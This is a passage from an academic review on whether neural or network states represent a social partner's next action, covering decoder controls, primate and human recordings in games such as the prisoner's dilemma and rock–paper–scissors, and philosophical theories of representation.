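Another baseline gives the decoder A's observations instead of A's internal state, to test whether r does more than pass on a cue that B also saw. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used this baseline on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The decoders predicted, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Decoders given the agent's internal state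 did far better than decoders given the board.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a network computes its states from its input, so the states cannot contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. Likewise, a perfect decoder would predict the other agent's action at least as well from an agent's observations as from its internal states. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask how easily a decoder can extract the information. Hewitt and colleagues make this idea precise by counting only the information that a chosen family of decoders, such as linear ones, can extract. In their example, an encrypted document and its plain text carry the same information about the document's topic, but only the plain text is useful to a reader without the key.

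If a decoder predicts B's next move better from A's internal activity, r, than from A's observations, A has done some computation that makes the move easier to predict. A may have been forecasting B's move or planning a move of its own that B will react to. The comparison is fair only if the observation decoder receives everything A has observed so far. Otherwise, r can give better predictions just because it retains information from earlier rounds.

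### Controls for the decoder and the network

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a decoder can learn without help from the structure it is supposed to reveal. They gave every word in a vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A decoder can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the decoder's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

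A linear decoder trained to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the language model ELMo scored 97.2% on that task and 71.2% on a control task with random labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. This more flexible decoder gained almost nothing on the real task but could memorise most of the random labels.

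To test a decoder that predicts partner B's next move, a researcher could give each recent history of play a random label. If the decoder learned these labels almost as well as B's real moves, it might be identifying each history and matching it to what B usually did next.

Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language, and favours weak decoders that underestimate the information present. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the researchers replaced a trained language model with a random one. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the model's internal states as well as the decoder, although it was meant to measure only the decoder.

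Researchers still use control tasks, but a decoder can have high selectivity even when the unit it reads stores only A's last move. A decoder that reads only this memory unit would predict with 90% accuracy the moves of a partner that copies A. It would stay close to chance on random labels for long histories, because its one input is either on or off. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the property in question, which is too strong for claims about partners. *Excess Separability* (2026) summarizes the consensus more cautiously, stating that a decoder's accuracy means something only relative to a declared control.

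Untrained networks provide another baseline. A network with random weights still mixes its inputs and, if it has memory, often retains traces of earlier ones. A decoder may be able to predict B's next action from those traces although the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a test in which decoders classified film reviews as positive or negative from each layer of BERT, a language model, and of 100 copies with random weights. Decoding from every layer of the trained model was far more accurate than guessing, but no layer's accuracy was statistically distinguishable from that of the random copies.

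The trained network may still contain the information despite a result like this. When the same researchers decoded parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies, and they note that much of the information was already available from the words themselves. Comparison with random copies tests whether training contributed anything, so it rules out memories that come from the architecture alone but not those the network learned to keep.

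A stricter comparison uses a network trained on the same task but in conditions where tracking its partner is less useful. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* includes this comparison and found that decoders recovered less about partners' abilities from agents that could not influence what their partners did. Monkeys have no direct equivalent of a random network, but recordings made before the animal learned the game would probably come closest.

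### Re-paired sessions and new partners

To rule out slow drift as the explanation for a decoder's accuracy, researchers need a baseline that preserves the drift. Shuffling B's actions within a session removes it, so a decoder may do better on the real data than on the shuffled data only because of drift. A better control is to pair A's activity from one session with B's actions from another, then fit and test the decoder as before. Re-pairing preserves the gradual changes in both series and anything that happens at the same stage of every session, such as a run of defections near the end. If the decoder does as well on the re-paired sessions as on the original ones, its accuracy is no evidence of a link between this A and this B.

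*Refit the Probe* (2026) applies the same idea to networks by exchanging whole sequences of labels between inputs. On a task with two equally common answers, the control decoders' accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while the real decoders were almost perfect. A narrower shuffle is useful when the main worry is timing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) exchanges labels only between states at the same position in a sequence, so that a decoder cannot gain by working out the position. The equivalent in a repeated game is to exchange B's actions only between games at the same round.

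Re-pairing needs a reasonable number of sessions. By the formula in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a real result that beats all 20 control versions has a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048, the lowest possible with 20 controls. The method also assumes that the sessions are interchangeable, which they are not in Harris's example of a decline across sessions. Because re-pairing breaks every link within a session, it cannot distinguish a forecast from a shared cue, a memory or an influence on B.

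Researchers can check whether a decoder has merely learned one partner's habits by testing it on held-out partners, which were not used to fit it. These partners have to differ in kind from the ones used for fitting. A decoder fitted to the memory unit with copying partners will do equally well with a new copier, but its accuracy will fall to 10% with a reverser. A decoder fitted to the forecast unit will stay at 90% with both, once A has learned what to expect. For a similar reason, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of how language models explain people's behaviour, kept entire types of scenario out of the decoders' training data.

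### Rounds that go wrong

Comparing successful and unsuccessful trials was informative in the experiment on shapes, but it can be uninformative in games with partners. In the game with copying partners only, A earns a point exactly when B copies, and a decoder that reads the memory unit is right in exactly the same rounds. The decoder is therefore right in every round that earns A a point and wrong in all the others, even though the unit stores only A's last move.

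Comparing rounds that are alike except for A's mistakes is more useful. Pohl and colleagues suggest testing whether r predicts errors, meaning variation in behaviour that the feature does not explain. Suppose A occasionally misreads the badge. Among rounds with the same last move, the same badge and the same move by B, a forecast unit should take a different value when A has misread the badge, and A should choose accordingly. A unit that responded to B's posture, or to another cue to what B was really about to do, should not change with A's mistakes.

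A unit that encodes A's own plan can look like one that forecasts B's action, but changing which choices earn points separates the two. If A expects B to go left, A should go left when matching earns the point and right when differing does. If A plans to go left, A goes left in both games. Even a unit that shows the forecast pattern might not guide A's choice, because an unrecorded state could be driving both. Pohl and colleagues note that no observational data can rule this out.

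## Neurons that predict a partner's choice: recordings from animals and humans

### Monkeys in the prisoner's dilemma

In the game that Haroush and Williams used, each monkey picked one of two symbols, and the two choices together set how much juice each animal got. The recorded monkey's share looked like this:

| Recorded monkey | Other monkey cooperates | Other monkey defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Large drink | Smallest drink |
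| Defects | Largest drink | Small drink |

The monkeys sat side by side and chose in random order. Neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen. The researchers recorded 353 neurons, and Harvard Medical School reports that about half were active during the task. Of these, about a quarter (roughly 45) fired differently depending on the recorded monkey's own choice, and about a third (roughly 60) depending on the choice that the other monkey had not yet revealed.

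The design addresses two rival explanations fairly well. Because the choices stayed hidden, the recorded monkey's choice could hardly influence the other's on the same trial. *Dedicated Representation of Others in the Macaque Frontal Cortex* also reports that the neurons that predicted the other monkey's choice were distinct from those tied to the recorded monkey's own choice, so they do not seem to encode its own plan.

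Expected reward is a less obvious alternative explanation. Under the payoffs in the table, the recorded monkey gets more juice if the other cooperates, whatever it chooses itself. A neuron that fires more when the monkey expects more juice would therefore predict the other's cooperation even if it represented only expected juice. But the monkey also gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so such a neuron should carry information about the monkey's own choice. Haroush and Williams found that the other-predictive neurons carried no information about the monkey's own choice or its expected reward, which makes it unlikely that they track the amount of juice. The finding is weaker evidence against the possibility that they only separate good outcomes from bad ones, because the monkey's two best outcomes are those in which the other cooperates.

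The published results do least to rule out shared history. The monkeys retaliated against defection and cooperated more after both had cooperated, so the last round helped predict the next one. The neurons' predictions were as accurate as those of an algorithm that used the animals' previous choices. Neurons that forecast the partner's choice would be about this accurate, since past choices are most of what a monkey has to go on, but so would neurons that only stored those choices, like the memory unit in the copying game. Science News' *Brain cells predict opponent’s move in game-playing monkeys* describes the cells as keeping track of the other monkey's behaviour in previous rounds as well as predicting its next move. If the neurons had been clearly more accurate than the algorithm, a record of past choices could not have been the whole explanation.

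Haroush and Williams also had monkeys play from separate rooms or against a computer. The animals cooperated less in both cases, and were less likely to keep cooperating after a round of mutual cooperation. The other-predictive neurons were much less active when the animals were apart. This suggests that the neurons have a social function, since a monkey could remember past moves without the other monkey in the room. However, a monkey that reciprocates less also has less need to remember the other's last move, so activity that stored that move might fall too.

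The researchers also used electrical stimulation to disrupt activity in the area during a series of trials. The monkeys then cooperated less, and in particular they returned cooperation less often. Haroush and Williams report that disruption did not change the monkeys' decisions when no net-positive outcome was possible. *Neuronal Circuits for Social Decision-Making and Their Clinical Implications*, a review, suggests based on this effect that the area has a fundamental role in predicting others' choices. That may be right, but the stimulation was not limited to the neurons that predicted the other monkey's choice. The monkeys would also have returned cooperation less often if the stimulation had made them lose track of the last round.

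### A partner who always follows the rule

Falcone and colleagues paired a monkey with a human, which let them control what the partner did. The monkey and the human took turns choosing between two identical targets, which appeared in two of four positions on a touch screen. One target was in the position that the last player had chosen, and the rule was to choose the other one. The monkey got a reward after every correct trial, including the human's. The researchers recorded 273 neurons in the medial frontal cortex and analysed their activity during a one-second delay between the appearance of the targets and the signal to move.

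The task rules out several explanations that the prisoner's dilemma leaves open. The human chose correctly on 99% of trials, so the monkey's expected reward hardly varied on the human's turns. Because the human sat beside the monkey, the monkey could not see the human's eye movements. Some neurons carried information about the previous target, but in the groups examined, this signal disappeared soon after the delay began.

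The drawback is that the human's future choice, b, always matches the correct target, c, because the researchers analysed only correct trials. H(b | c) is therefore 0, meaning that once the correct target is known, there is no uncertainty about the human's choice for a neuron's activity to reduce. A neuron's conditional sensitivity to the human's choice, with the correct target held fixed, is then 0/0, which is undefined. Including the human's errors would not have helped much, because recording a neuron during 100 human trials would have captured only about one error.

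Cirillo, Ferrucci and colleagues (2018) used much the same task in *Coding of Self and Other's Future Choices in Dorsal Premotor Cortex*. They acknowledge that, because their human partner was always correct, the neurons active before the human's choice may represent either what the human will do or what the human should do.

Some neurons responded differently depending on whose turn it was, which rules out the simplest version of the "should" reading, in which a neuron codes only the correct target. Falcone and colleagues found neurons that distinguished the targets only on the human's turns, and 29 that did so on both players' turns. Of those 29, 12 switched preference, for example from the right-hand target on the monkey's turns to the left-hand one on the human's. These neurons seem to respond to a combination of target and agent, but that combination could be either "the human should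 go left" or "the human will go left".

A third possibility is that a neuron's activity before the human's choice is part of the monkey's preparation for its own next turn. Under the rule, the next player, who may be the monkey, has to avoid the target the human chooses.

To test whether a neuron predicts what the human will choose or codes what the human should choose, researchers could have the human sometimes break the rule in a regular way, such as by repeating the previous target whenever wearing a red glove. Once the monkey had learned this pattern, a neuron that predicted the human's choice would signal the repeated target on red-glove trials, while a neuron that coded the correct target would still signal the correct one. To distinguish prediction from preparation for the next turn, the researchers could signal to the monkey that the next trial would use new targets, making the human's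 current choice irrelevant to that trial.

It is also unclear how many neurons in the premotor study are specific to the human. Cirillo and colleagues recorded 328 neurons, 80 of which distinguished the left target from the right during the delay. They classed 51 of these as monkey-only, 14 as human-only and 15 as both-agents. A neuron counted as human-only if it passed a significance test on the human's turns and failed it on the monkey's. Of the 328 neurons, 262 failed on the monkey's turns. With a 5% threshold, about 13 of those would pass on the human's turns by chance even if none responded to the human's target, which is close to the 14 the researchers found.

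The evidence is stronger for the 15 neurons in the both-agents group, because chance would produce only about 3. All but one of the 15 preferred the same side whoever was choosing, and Cirillo and colleagues suggest that they may represent the goal set by the rule. The researchers could also decode the human's target well above chance from all 328 neurons together. So the area seems to carry information about the target on the human's turns, but these counts are weak evidence for neurons dedicated to the human. Falcone and colleagues used a looser criterion, a difference between any two of the four positions, which makes false positives more likely.

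### Simulating the partner's decision

Grabenhorst, Báez-Mendoza and colleagues (2019) recorded from the amygdala, a group of nuclei in the temporal lobe. In *Primate Amygdala Neurons Simulate Decision Processes of Social Partners*, they make the stronger claim that some neurons there reproduce the partner's decision process as well as predict its result.

Two monkeys faced each other across a touch screen and took turns choosing between two pictures that appeared one after the other. One picture gave a large reward with probability 0.85 and the other with probability 0.15, and these probabilities reversed from time to time. Each monkey had its own pair of pictures until the researchers swapped the pairs halfway through the session. The monkeys found the better picture sooner after the swap than when they had to learn from their own choices alone, so they had learned from watching. The watching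 monkey received nothing on its partner's turns, so its neural activity on those turns is unlikely to reflect an expectation of immediate reward.

To separate choice from value, the researchers estimated each picture's value to each monkey from the choices and rewards so far. They then used multiple regression, which estimates the contribution of each variable with the others held fixed. Of 205 neurons, 31 predicted the partner's choice with value held fixed, more than the roughly 10 expected by chance. Another 37 predicted the recorded monkey's own choice, and 9 predicted both. In 22 neurons, activity on the partner's turns first reflected the value of a picture and then, before the partner moved, which picture it would choose.

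Grabenhorst and colleagues call the neurons active before the partner's choices simulation neurons, because their activity resembles a decision in progress. Activity rose with the value of one picture and fell with the value of the other, as it would if the options were competing. Signals about the partner's choice were also stronger when one picture was clearly better. The same patterns appeared when the recorded monkey made its own decisions. On the monkey's own turns, 21 neurons signalled a choice and then an arm movement, but none did so on the partner's turns. This would make sense if the monkey was working through a decision without acting on it.

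They also built a computer model in which simulation neurons combine signals about value with signals about whose turn it is. The model reproduced the main features of the recordings. But they had based its parts on the types of neuron they had recorded, so its success is stronger evidence that the proposed circuit could work than that the amygdala contains it.

There is fairly good evidence that these neurons take part in something like a decision, but it is harder to tell whose decision it is. The watching monkey will soon be given the same pictures as its partner, so it has its own reason to work out which one is better. If it concludes that the striped picture is better, this conclusion will usually predict the partner's choice, because the partner wants the better picture too. Holding value fixed does not exclude this explanation, because a judgment that one picture is better is all-or-nothing,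 like a choice, and can match the partner's choices more closely than a graded estimate of value does.

Several of the findings fit both explanations. In sessions where the neurons predicted the partner's choices more accurately, the recorded monkey learned faster after the swap, as one would expect if it had been evaluating the pictures for itself. When the two monkeys' estimated values differed markedly, activity on the partner's turns followed the partner's values, which is some evidence that the activity concerns the partner. But the partner's values came from rewards that the recorded monkey had watched the partner receive, and those rewards were also the recorded monkey's best evidence about the pictures. Making a picture good for the partner and bad for the recorded monkey would separate the two explanations. Grabenhorst and colleagues did not test a computer opponent, and they did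 not change the neurons' activity to see what the monkey would do.

They also argue that separate circuits handle the monkey's own decisions and its partner's, because more neurons predicted one animal's choice than predicted both. The test statistics they report imply that the 9 neurons that predicted both are not counted among the 31 that predicted the partner's choice or the 37 that predicted the monkey's own, which makes the totals 40 and 46. If the two kinds of prediction were independent across the 205 neurons, about 40 × 46 / 205 ≈ 9 neurons would show both, as they found. So the neurons that predict the partner's choice are not simply the monkey's own decision neurons. But the two groups overlap as much as expected by chance, and two dedicated circuits should overlap less.

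### Plans that cover both partners

*An evolutionary conserved neural mechanism for interpersonal coordination in primates* (Sacheli, Grasso and colleagues, 2026) defines a dyadic motor plan as a motor representation that takes into account both the actions an agent must execute and those its partner must perform to achieve their goal. For example, when two people carry a sofa through a door, one of them may have in mind "I go backwards while you lift your end". This plan will predict the other person's lifting if that person does their part.

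A joint plan concerns B's action, as a forecast unit does. But A may never have been confident that B would lift, and if B does not, the joint plan fails as plans do, because someone has not carried out their part. It therefore fits neither the copying game's definition of a plan unit nor its definition of a forecast unit.

Sacheli and colleagues tested 50 people and two monkeys on the same task. Each player moved a cursor with a joystick. On solo trials, one player guided a circle to a target while the other kept still. On joint trials, the circle stayed midway between the two cursors, and the trial failed if the cursors drifted too far apart. The researchers scanned one person from each pair with functional MRI and recorded electrical activity in the dorsal premotor cortex of both monkeys at once.

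Both species moved in straighter lines on joint trials, which kept the cursors closer together. The slower monkey also began its movements about 63 milliseconds sooner than it did alone, and coordination was better when its reaction time was closer to its partner's average on earlier trials. Decoders using activity from the monkeys' premotor cortex could tell joint trials from solo ones with 80–90% accuracy during the reaction time. Around the start of the movement, they could tell well-coordinated trials from poorly coordinated ones about as accurately.

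These results support the view that the players adjusted their movements to each other in advance. They are weaker evidence for a plan that includes the partner's action, because neither decoder predicted what the partner would do. Joint trials were harder than solo trials, and the monkeys knew from a colour cue which kind was coming, so a decoder could separate the two kinds without any information about the partner's movement. The recorded monkey may simply have prepared its own movement better before well-coordinated trials.

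The task also sent both players to the same target, so A's part and B's part never differed. If A had to make the same movement while B's part varied, a joint plan should change with B's part, unlike a plan for A alone. A forecast of B's action would also change, so to distinguish it from a joint plan, the researcher would also need trials on which A had reason to expect B not to do its part.

### People playing rock, paper, scissors

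Rock–paper–scissors players have little reason to form a joint plan, because each wants an outcome the other is trying to avoid. In *Neural decoding of competitive decision-making in Rock–Paper–Scissors*, Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 31 pairs of people. Each pair played 480 games from separate rooms, with two seconds to decide, two to respond and one for feedback in each game.

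Decoders could identify a player's own move from their brain activity while they were still deciding. They could also identify the opponent's previous move, but not the next one until the feedback appeared on the screen. The information players carried about the opponent's previous move therefore did not predict the next one.

In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the monkeys' choices depended noticeably on the previous round, so a record of that round would predict the next choice. The neurons recorded by Haroush and Williams might therefore store only history and still predict the partner's choice, though the comparison does not show that they do.

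The human result is limited because scalp recordings are much coarser than recordings of single neurons, and because Moerel and colleagues set up their statistical test to treat small effects as no effect. The players were also somewhat predictable. About half chose rock most often, and an algorithm that used their earlier moves could guess the next one better than chance. Players may have forecast their opponents' moves, but too inaccurately for the forecasts to show up as information about the actual moves.

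One solution is to look for the player's prediction, whether or not it comes true. *Interpersonal neural synchrony when predicting others' actions during a game of rock-paper-scissors* (Kayhan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) used a design that would allow this. In two of the study's conditions, players pressed a button each round to record which move they expected from the other player. In one condition, they then had to play the move that would beat it. In the other, both players won if each predicted the other's move correctly and the two moves matched. A player who expected rock therefore played paper in the first condition and rock in the second.

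Like changing which choices earn points in the copying game, this separates the player's forecast from the player's own action. A researcher could fit a decoder to the predictions in the same-move condition and test it in the other. When the player expected rock, the decoder would output "rock" if it read a forecast and "paper" if it read a plan. The recorded predictions would also let the researcher check whether the activity follows a player's forecast when it is wrong. In this study, Kayhan and colleagues measured how closely the two players' brain signals rose and fell together, and did not decode the predictions.

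### Synchrony between brains

Synchrony between two brains is weaker evidence that A represents B's next action than activity in A that predicts B's choice. Synchrony links A's internal state only to B's internal state, not to what B does next. If neurons in both monkeys fire at the start of every trial, their activity will be synchronized even if it carries no information about what either monkey will choose. A could also forecast B's moves perfectly while their brain rhythms had little in common. Moerel and colleagues likewise point out that synchrony measures cannot directly show what information about a decision or prediction a brain encodes.

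Synchrony also has no direction in time unless one brain leads the other, whereas a forecast has to exist before the action it concerns. A shared cause would usually make activity rise in both brains at the same moment. Even if one brain's activity did come first, that would not establish that it was a forecast, as the coupled systems showed.

Recording single neurons doesn't remove these problems. A 2026 conference poster from Stanford University, *Neuronal-Level Underpinnings of Interbrain Synchronization During Social Interactions*, describes such recordings from the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex of two monkeys at once as they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The average firing rates in the two brains were correlated most strongly at zero delay, with smaller peaks at other delays. Pairs of neurons in different brains were also more strongly correlated than in two kinds of shuffled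 data. One shuffle preserved the visual feedback about decisions that both animals saw, so this feedback cannot explain all of the synchrony.

The poster concludes that the synchrony reflects a richer social context. But shared feedback is not the only possible common cause, because both monkeys had also experienced the same sequence of rounds and each may have been storing it. The poster describes the relation between synchrony and opponent modelling as unknown and does not report that synchrony predicted either monkey's next choice.

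Two animals' brain activity can also synchronize because they move at the same time. Sacheli and colleagues found that premotor activity in their two monkeys peaked closer together in time on joint trials than on solo trials. But the monkeys' reaction times were also closer together on joint trials. Since these peaks occur around the start of a movement, starting to move at similar times would bring them closer together, whatever each monkey expected of the other.

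Kayhan and colleagues tested the link between synchrony and prediction more directly. They used near-infrared light to measure changes in blood oxygen in the brains of 31 pairs of players. The pairs played the game in two prediction conditions and in a free-play condition, and each person also made moves alone. The researchers expected synchrony to be highest when the players had to predict each other. In the right temporo-parietal junction, a region associated with thinking about other people's intentions, synchrony was higher in all three interactive conditions than when people played alone. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, it was highest in free play, and significantly higher than when players had to predict and match each other's moves.

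Their control analysis also suggests that some of the synchrony was unrelated to the game. Real pairs were more synchronized than randomly re-paired players even during rest periods, when everyone sat still with their eyes closed. This difference appeared only in the signal from deoxygenated blood. The signal from oxygenated blood, which most earlier studies had used, showed no overall difference between real and random pairs.

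Kayhan and colleagues suggest that the structured prediction tasks may have disrupted natural interaction, and that their method may have been too slow to isolate the moment of prediction. They averaged over whole trials, which lasted 15 seconds in the prediction conditions. They also consider that players may have chosen at random without trying to predict. But players pressed a button to record a prediction in every round of those conditions, and synchrony was no higher than in free play, where nobody had to predict. If synchrony does not rise when people are reporting predictions, a rise in synchrony is poor evidence that two animals are making predictions.

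## What would make a state about the partner's future: theories of representation

Whether a neuron that predicts a partner's choice also represents it depends partly on what a representation is. Baker and colleagues sort scientists' and philosophers' accounts of representation into three levels, each suited to a different kind of research.

At Level 1, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, as long as the dependence is not spurious. A person's heart rate represents their excitement, and green leaves represent past sunlight. Requiring that the dependence not be spurious excludes two series that merely drifted together, but little else. Causes represent their effects at this level, so if a monkey's plan to defect makes its partner glare and then retaliate, the plan represents both responses, even if the monkey expected neither. In the copying game, the three units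 that hold A's last move, A's plan and A's forecast all represent B's next move in this sense.

At Level 2, the information must also matter to the agent's goals and be in a format the agent could use. This allows a representation to be wrong. People often see faces in electrical outlets, and a brain area that responds to faces might respond to outlets in the same way. At Level 1, the area correctly represents "a face or an outlet", but at Level 2, if its task is to find other people, its response to an outlet is a mistake. The researcher has to decide what the task is, however. A researcher could say the memory unit is wrong whenever B fails to copy, because its task is to predict B, or that it is right, because its task is to keep track of A's own moves. Level 2 gives no way to determine which view is correct.

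At Level 3, the state has to affect what the agent does. A misrepresentation is then a state that makes the agent act as if something were so when it isn't, for example by closing its hand to grasp an object that isn't there. But an effect on behaviour does not show what a state represents, or even that it represents anything. A stroke has no content, yet it can change how a frog snaps at prey. Biologists have known for decades that cells in the frog's optic tectum, a visual area, respond to moving dark spots and help to produce the snap. They still disagree about whether the cells represent food or small moving objects.

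Baker and colleagues informally polled researchers at a 2024 conference, asking at which level they thought about representation and at which level they published. Some thought at a higher level than they published, but nobody did the reverse. Research on partners often shows the same gap, with researchers using a decoder that gives Level 1 or Level 2 evidence and then drawing a conclusion about what the agent expects.

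The levels do not include an account of what fixes a state's content. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, require a representation to correlate with its object, affect behaviour, and be necessary for that behaviour. They also require a purpose that determines which cases are misrepresentations. Most of the philosophical disagreement is about where this purpose comes from.

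### States with the job of indicating something

On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The state could not then represent B's next move, because a future action cannot cause a present state. At best, it would represent something earlier, such as B's habits. The theory also implies that a state can never misrepresent, since it would always represent whatever caused it.

Fred Dretske's informational theory avoids both problems by adding a function. In Feser's (2010) example, when a fault makes a doorbell ring, people still take the ring to mean that someone pressed the button, because the bell's function is to indicate that. People gave the doorbell its function, but Dretske thought that biological needs and learning could give functions to internal states. In an example from the abstract of *Dretske on naturalizing the mind*, a state that is supposed to indicate that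 it's dark has the content "it's dark" even when it isn't.

A state can indicate something that does not cause it. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that respond to magnetic north, and swimming that way takes them to water without oxygen, where they thrive. *Structural representations* (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, 2017) uses these bacteria to show that a detector can be usefully selective for something it has no causal contact with. A detector and its target may also share a common cause. So a state in A could in principle have the function of indicating B's next move, even though B has not made it yet.

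The memory unit responds to A's last move, which usually goes with B's next move, much as the magnets respond to north, which usually goes with oxygen-free water. The unit represents whichever of the two moves it has the function of indicating. A learned to repeat its moves only because B copies them, which suggests that the unit's function is to indicate B's next move.

Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's combination of correlation and function fails to produce representation. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that it does not ensure that misrepresentation is possible. The copying game shows one way error could be hard to identify. While A was learning, the memory unit was a perfect sign only that B would go left with probability 0.9. If that is the unit's content, the content isn't false in the rounds when B goes right.

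### What has to be true for the action to succeed

Another approach starts from what the state makes the agent do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* credits Ruth Millikan's 1984 book with the first full formulation of teleosemantics, the view that representations must be understood through their biological functions. In her version, one system produces a representation and another, the consumer, acts on it. The representation's content is the condition that explains why acting on the representation has succeeded in the past.

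David Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. Running into a tree is the right response to a leopard, so the call that prompts it means that there is a leopard.

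In the copying game, the consumer is whatever part of A chooses its move. When the memory unit is high, A goes left, which earns a point if B goes left too. The condition that explains A's success is therefore that B will go left. On a consumer-based theory, even the memory unit can represent B's next move, although no part of A computes what B will do. When B fails to copy, the unit's content is false.

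The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a case to show how strange this kind of result can be. Imaginary creatures called kimus like the red light of the setting sun and climb hills at dusk to see it. Climbing helps them survive because it keeps them away from snorfs, predators that hunt only in the valleys, so the state that makes them climb should represent the absence of snorfs. But a kimu may never have met a snorf and could not recognise one, and Pietroski thinks the state represents redness.

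Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, accepts the conclusion about snorfs, at least if kimus are simple creatures without conscious experience. In his own example, a state responds to patches of light on the ground, where prey tends to land a short time later. He holds that such a state would represent the location of the prey. The state occurs before the prey arrives, just as a forecast of a partner's move occurs before the move.

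On Karen Neander's theory, a state's content depends on what the organism is causally sensitive to and can tell apart. If a frog snaps at a small black pellet, she argues, its detector has not malfunctioned, so it has not mistaken the pellet for a fly. By the same reasoning, the memory unit represents A's last move, since that is all it responds to. On this view, even a forecast unit would have trouble representing B's next move, because A cannot be causally sensitive to something that hasn't happened.

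Shea replies that a state can misrepresent even when all of A's parts work properly, because the surroundings may have changed since A learned the behaviour. He also argues that the contents Neander assigns explain failure poorly. If a toad moves somewhere full of small dark things that aren't food, "small dark thing" is true every time it snaps, and the toad still goes hungry. Similarly, if A keeps repeating its moves against a new partner that reverses them, "I went left" is true in every round that A loses. This is a good reason to want a content that can be false. But we can also explain A's failure using only true contents, by saying that A has a habit that no longer works.

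### The most direct explanation of success

Shea's theory combines Dretske's interest in correlation with Millikan's in success. A state carries exploitable information about a condition if the condition is more or less likely when the state occurs, for the same underlying reason throughout some range of cases. When every partner copies, the memory unit carries such information about B's next move, because B's copying always explains the correlation.

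The information also has to help explain how the agent performs what Shea calls a task function, an outcome that the agent can succeed or fail at producing. The agent produces this outcome robustly, from different starting points and in different conditions, and evolution, learning or the outcome's contribution to the agent's survival has reinforced it.

Shea illustrates the theory with a simple robot that moves along a workbench to a charging point. One internal component, r, correlates with the robot's position, and another, t, with the position of the charger. A third component holds the difference, t − r, and a fourth uses it to set the robot's speed. These correlations explain how the robot reaches the charger. If a lamp stands at one end of the bench, r also correlates with the brightness of the light. But brightness helps explain the robot's success only because it correlates with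 position, so Shea calls its role mediated. A component's content comes from the correlations whose role is unmediated.

This standard favours "B will go left" over "I went left" as the content of the memory unit in the copying game. The unit correlates more strongly with A's last move, but on Shea's theory the stronger correlation does not necessarily determine the content. B's next move directly explains why A earns a point, whereas A's last move helps to explain it only because B tends to copy that move.

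A defender of the stricter reading could question whether matching B is a task function. An agent that always repeats itself does not adjust to anything about B, and it stops matching as soon as B's rule changes. Shea contrasts task functions with the firing pin of a rifle, where a chain of immediate causes fully explains how the pin works. The repeating agent is closer to the firing pin than the robot is, although the agent does reach the same outcome from two different starting moves.

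Shea's theory also covers plans. He distinguishes descriptive content (that something is so) from directive content (to bring something about). The plan unit has the directive content "go left", which is not false when B goes right.

Some states have both kinds of content. When a person holds out an arm, the motor command directs the arm to rise. Muscles in the legs and pelvis tense before any feedback arrives, because other parts of the motor system use the command as a sign that the arm will soon be up. Shea concludes that the command also represents that the arm will be up. A plan could come to represent a partner's response in the same way if another part of A used the plan to go left as a sign that B will go left in the following round, and prepared for it. The plan would then both direct A's move and represent B's response, which it helps to cause.

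An instruction can concern the partner too. If a monkey has learned to cooperate because this makes its partner cooperate later, its plan might have the directive content "get the other to cooperate". Neural activity with that content would predict the partner's cooperation without being a forecast of it. If the partner defected, the monkey would have failed to get what it wanted, which is different from being wrong about what would happen.

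### "My last move" or "your next move"?

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such contents indeterminacy. Their usual example is the frog, whose state could represent a fly, food or a small dark moving thing. In the copying game, the memory unit has at least three candidates:

- I went left last round.
- B will go left.
- Going left will earn a point.

Theories based on success count against the first candidate, but they have more trouble telling the other two apart, because going left earns a point exactly when B goes left. If A had learned the same habit from a slot machine, its memory unit would work the same way but could not represent B, because there would be no B. If "B will go left" is the right content when A plays a partner, that is because of A's history, not because anything in A treats partners differently from machines.

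Shea gives some reasons for preferring one candidate content to another. He rejects "something that will promote fitness" as the content of the frog's state because it restates the frog's success instead of explaining it. "Going left will earn a point" seems open to a similar objection. But he also accepts that his robot's state could equally well represent a charger or a place worth reaching, since the robot never encounters one without the other. He thinks simple systems have somewhat indeterminate contents, and that a theory should reflect this.

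That seems right for an agent that has only ever matched copying partners. There may be nothing in the agent that determines whether its memory unit represents the past or the future. This is a problem for the claim that the unit represents B's next action, because the evidence would support the other descriptions nearly as well.

More varied experience reduces the indeterminacy. If A learns to play both copiers and reversers, it has to combine its memory of its last move with the partner's badge. On the best explanation of A's success, the memory unit then has the content "I went left", the badge unit "B is a copier" and the unit that combines them "B will go left". These contents also have to fit together. Shea illustrates this constraint with a brain area that uses one signal for whether colour or motion matters and another for which colour or motion is present.

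If A also plays games in which it earns points for differing from B, "B will go left" no longer implies "going left will earn a point". A unit in A can therefore represent B's next move more definitely if A has had to distinguish that move from A's own history and from reward. This depends on the games A learned from, not only on those the researcher uses to test it.

### Relays and models

Artiga (2026) calls a view liberal if it counts detectors as representations. Detectors are mechanisms that respond to something specific and cause a particular effect. Many philosophers want stricter standards, partly because opponents of representation accuse liberal theories of making the concept trivial.

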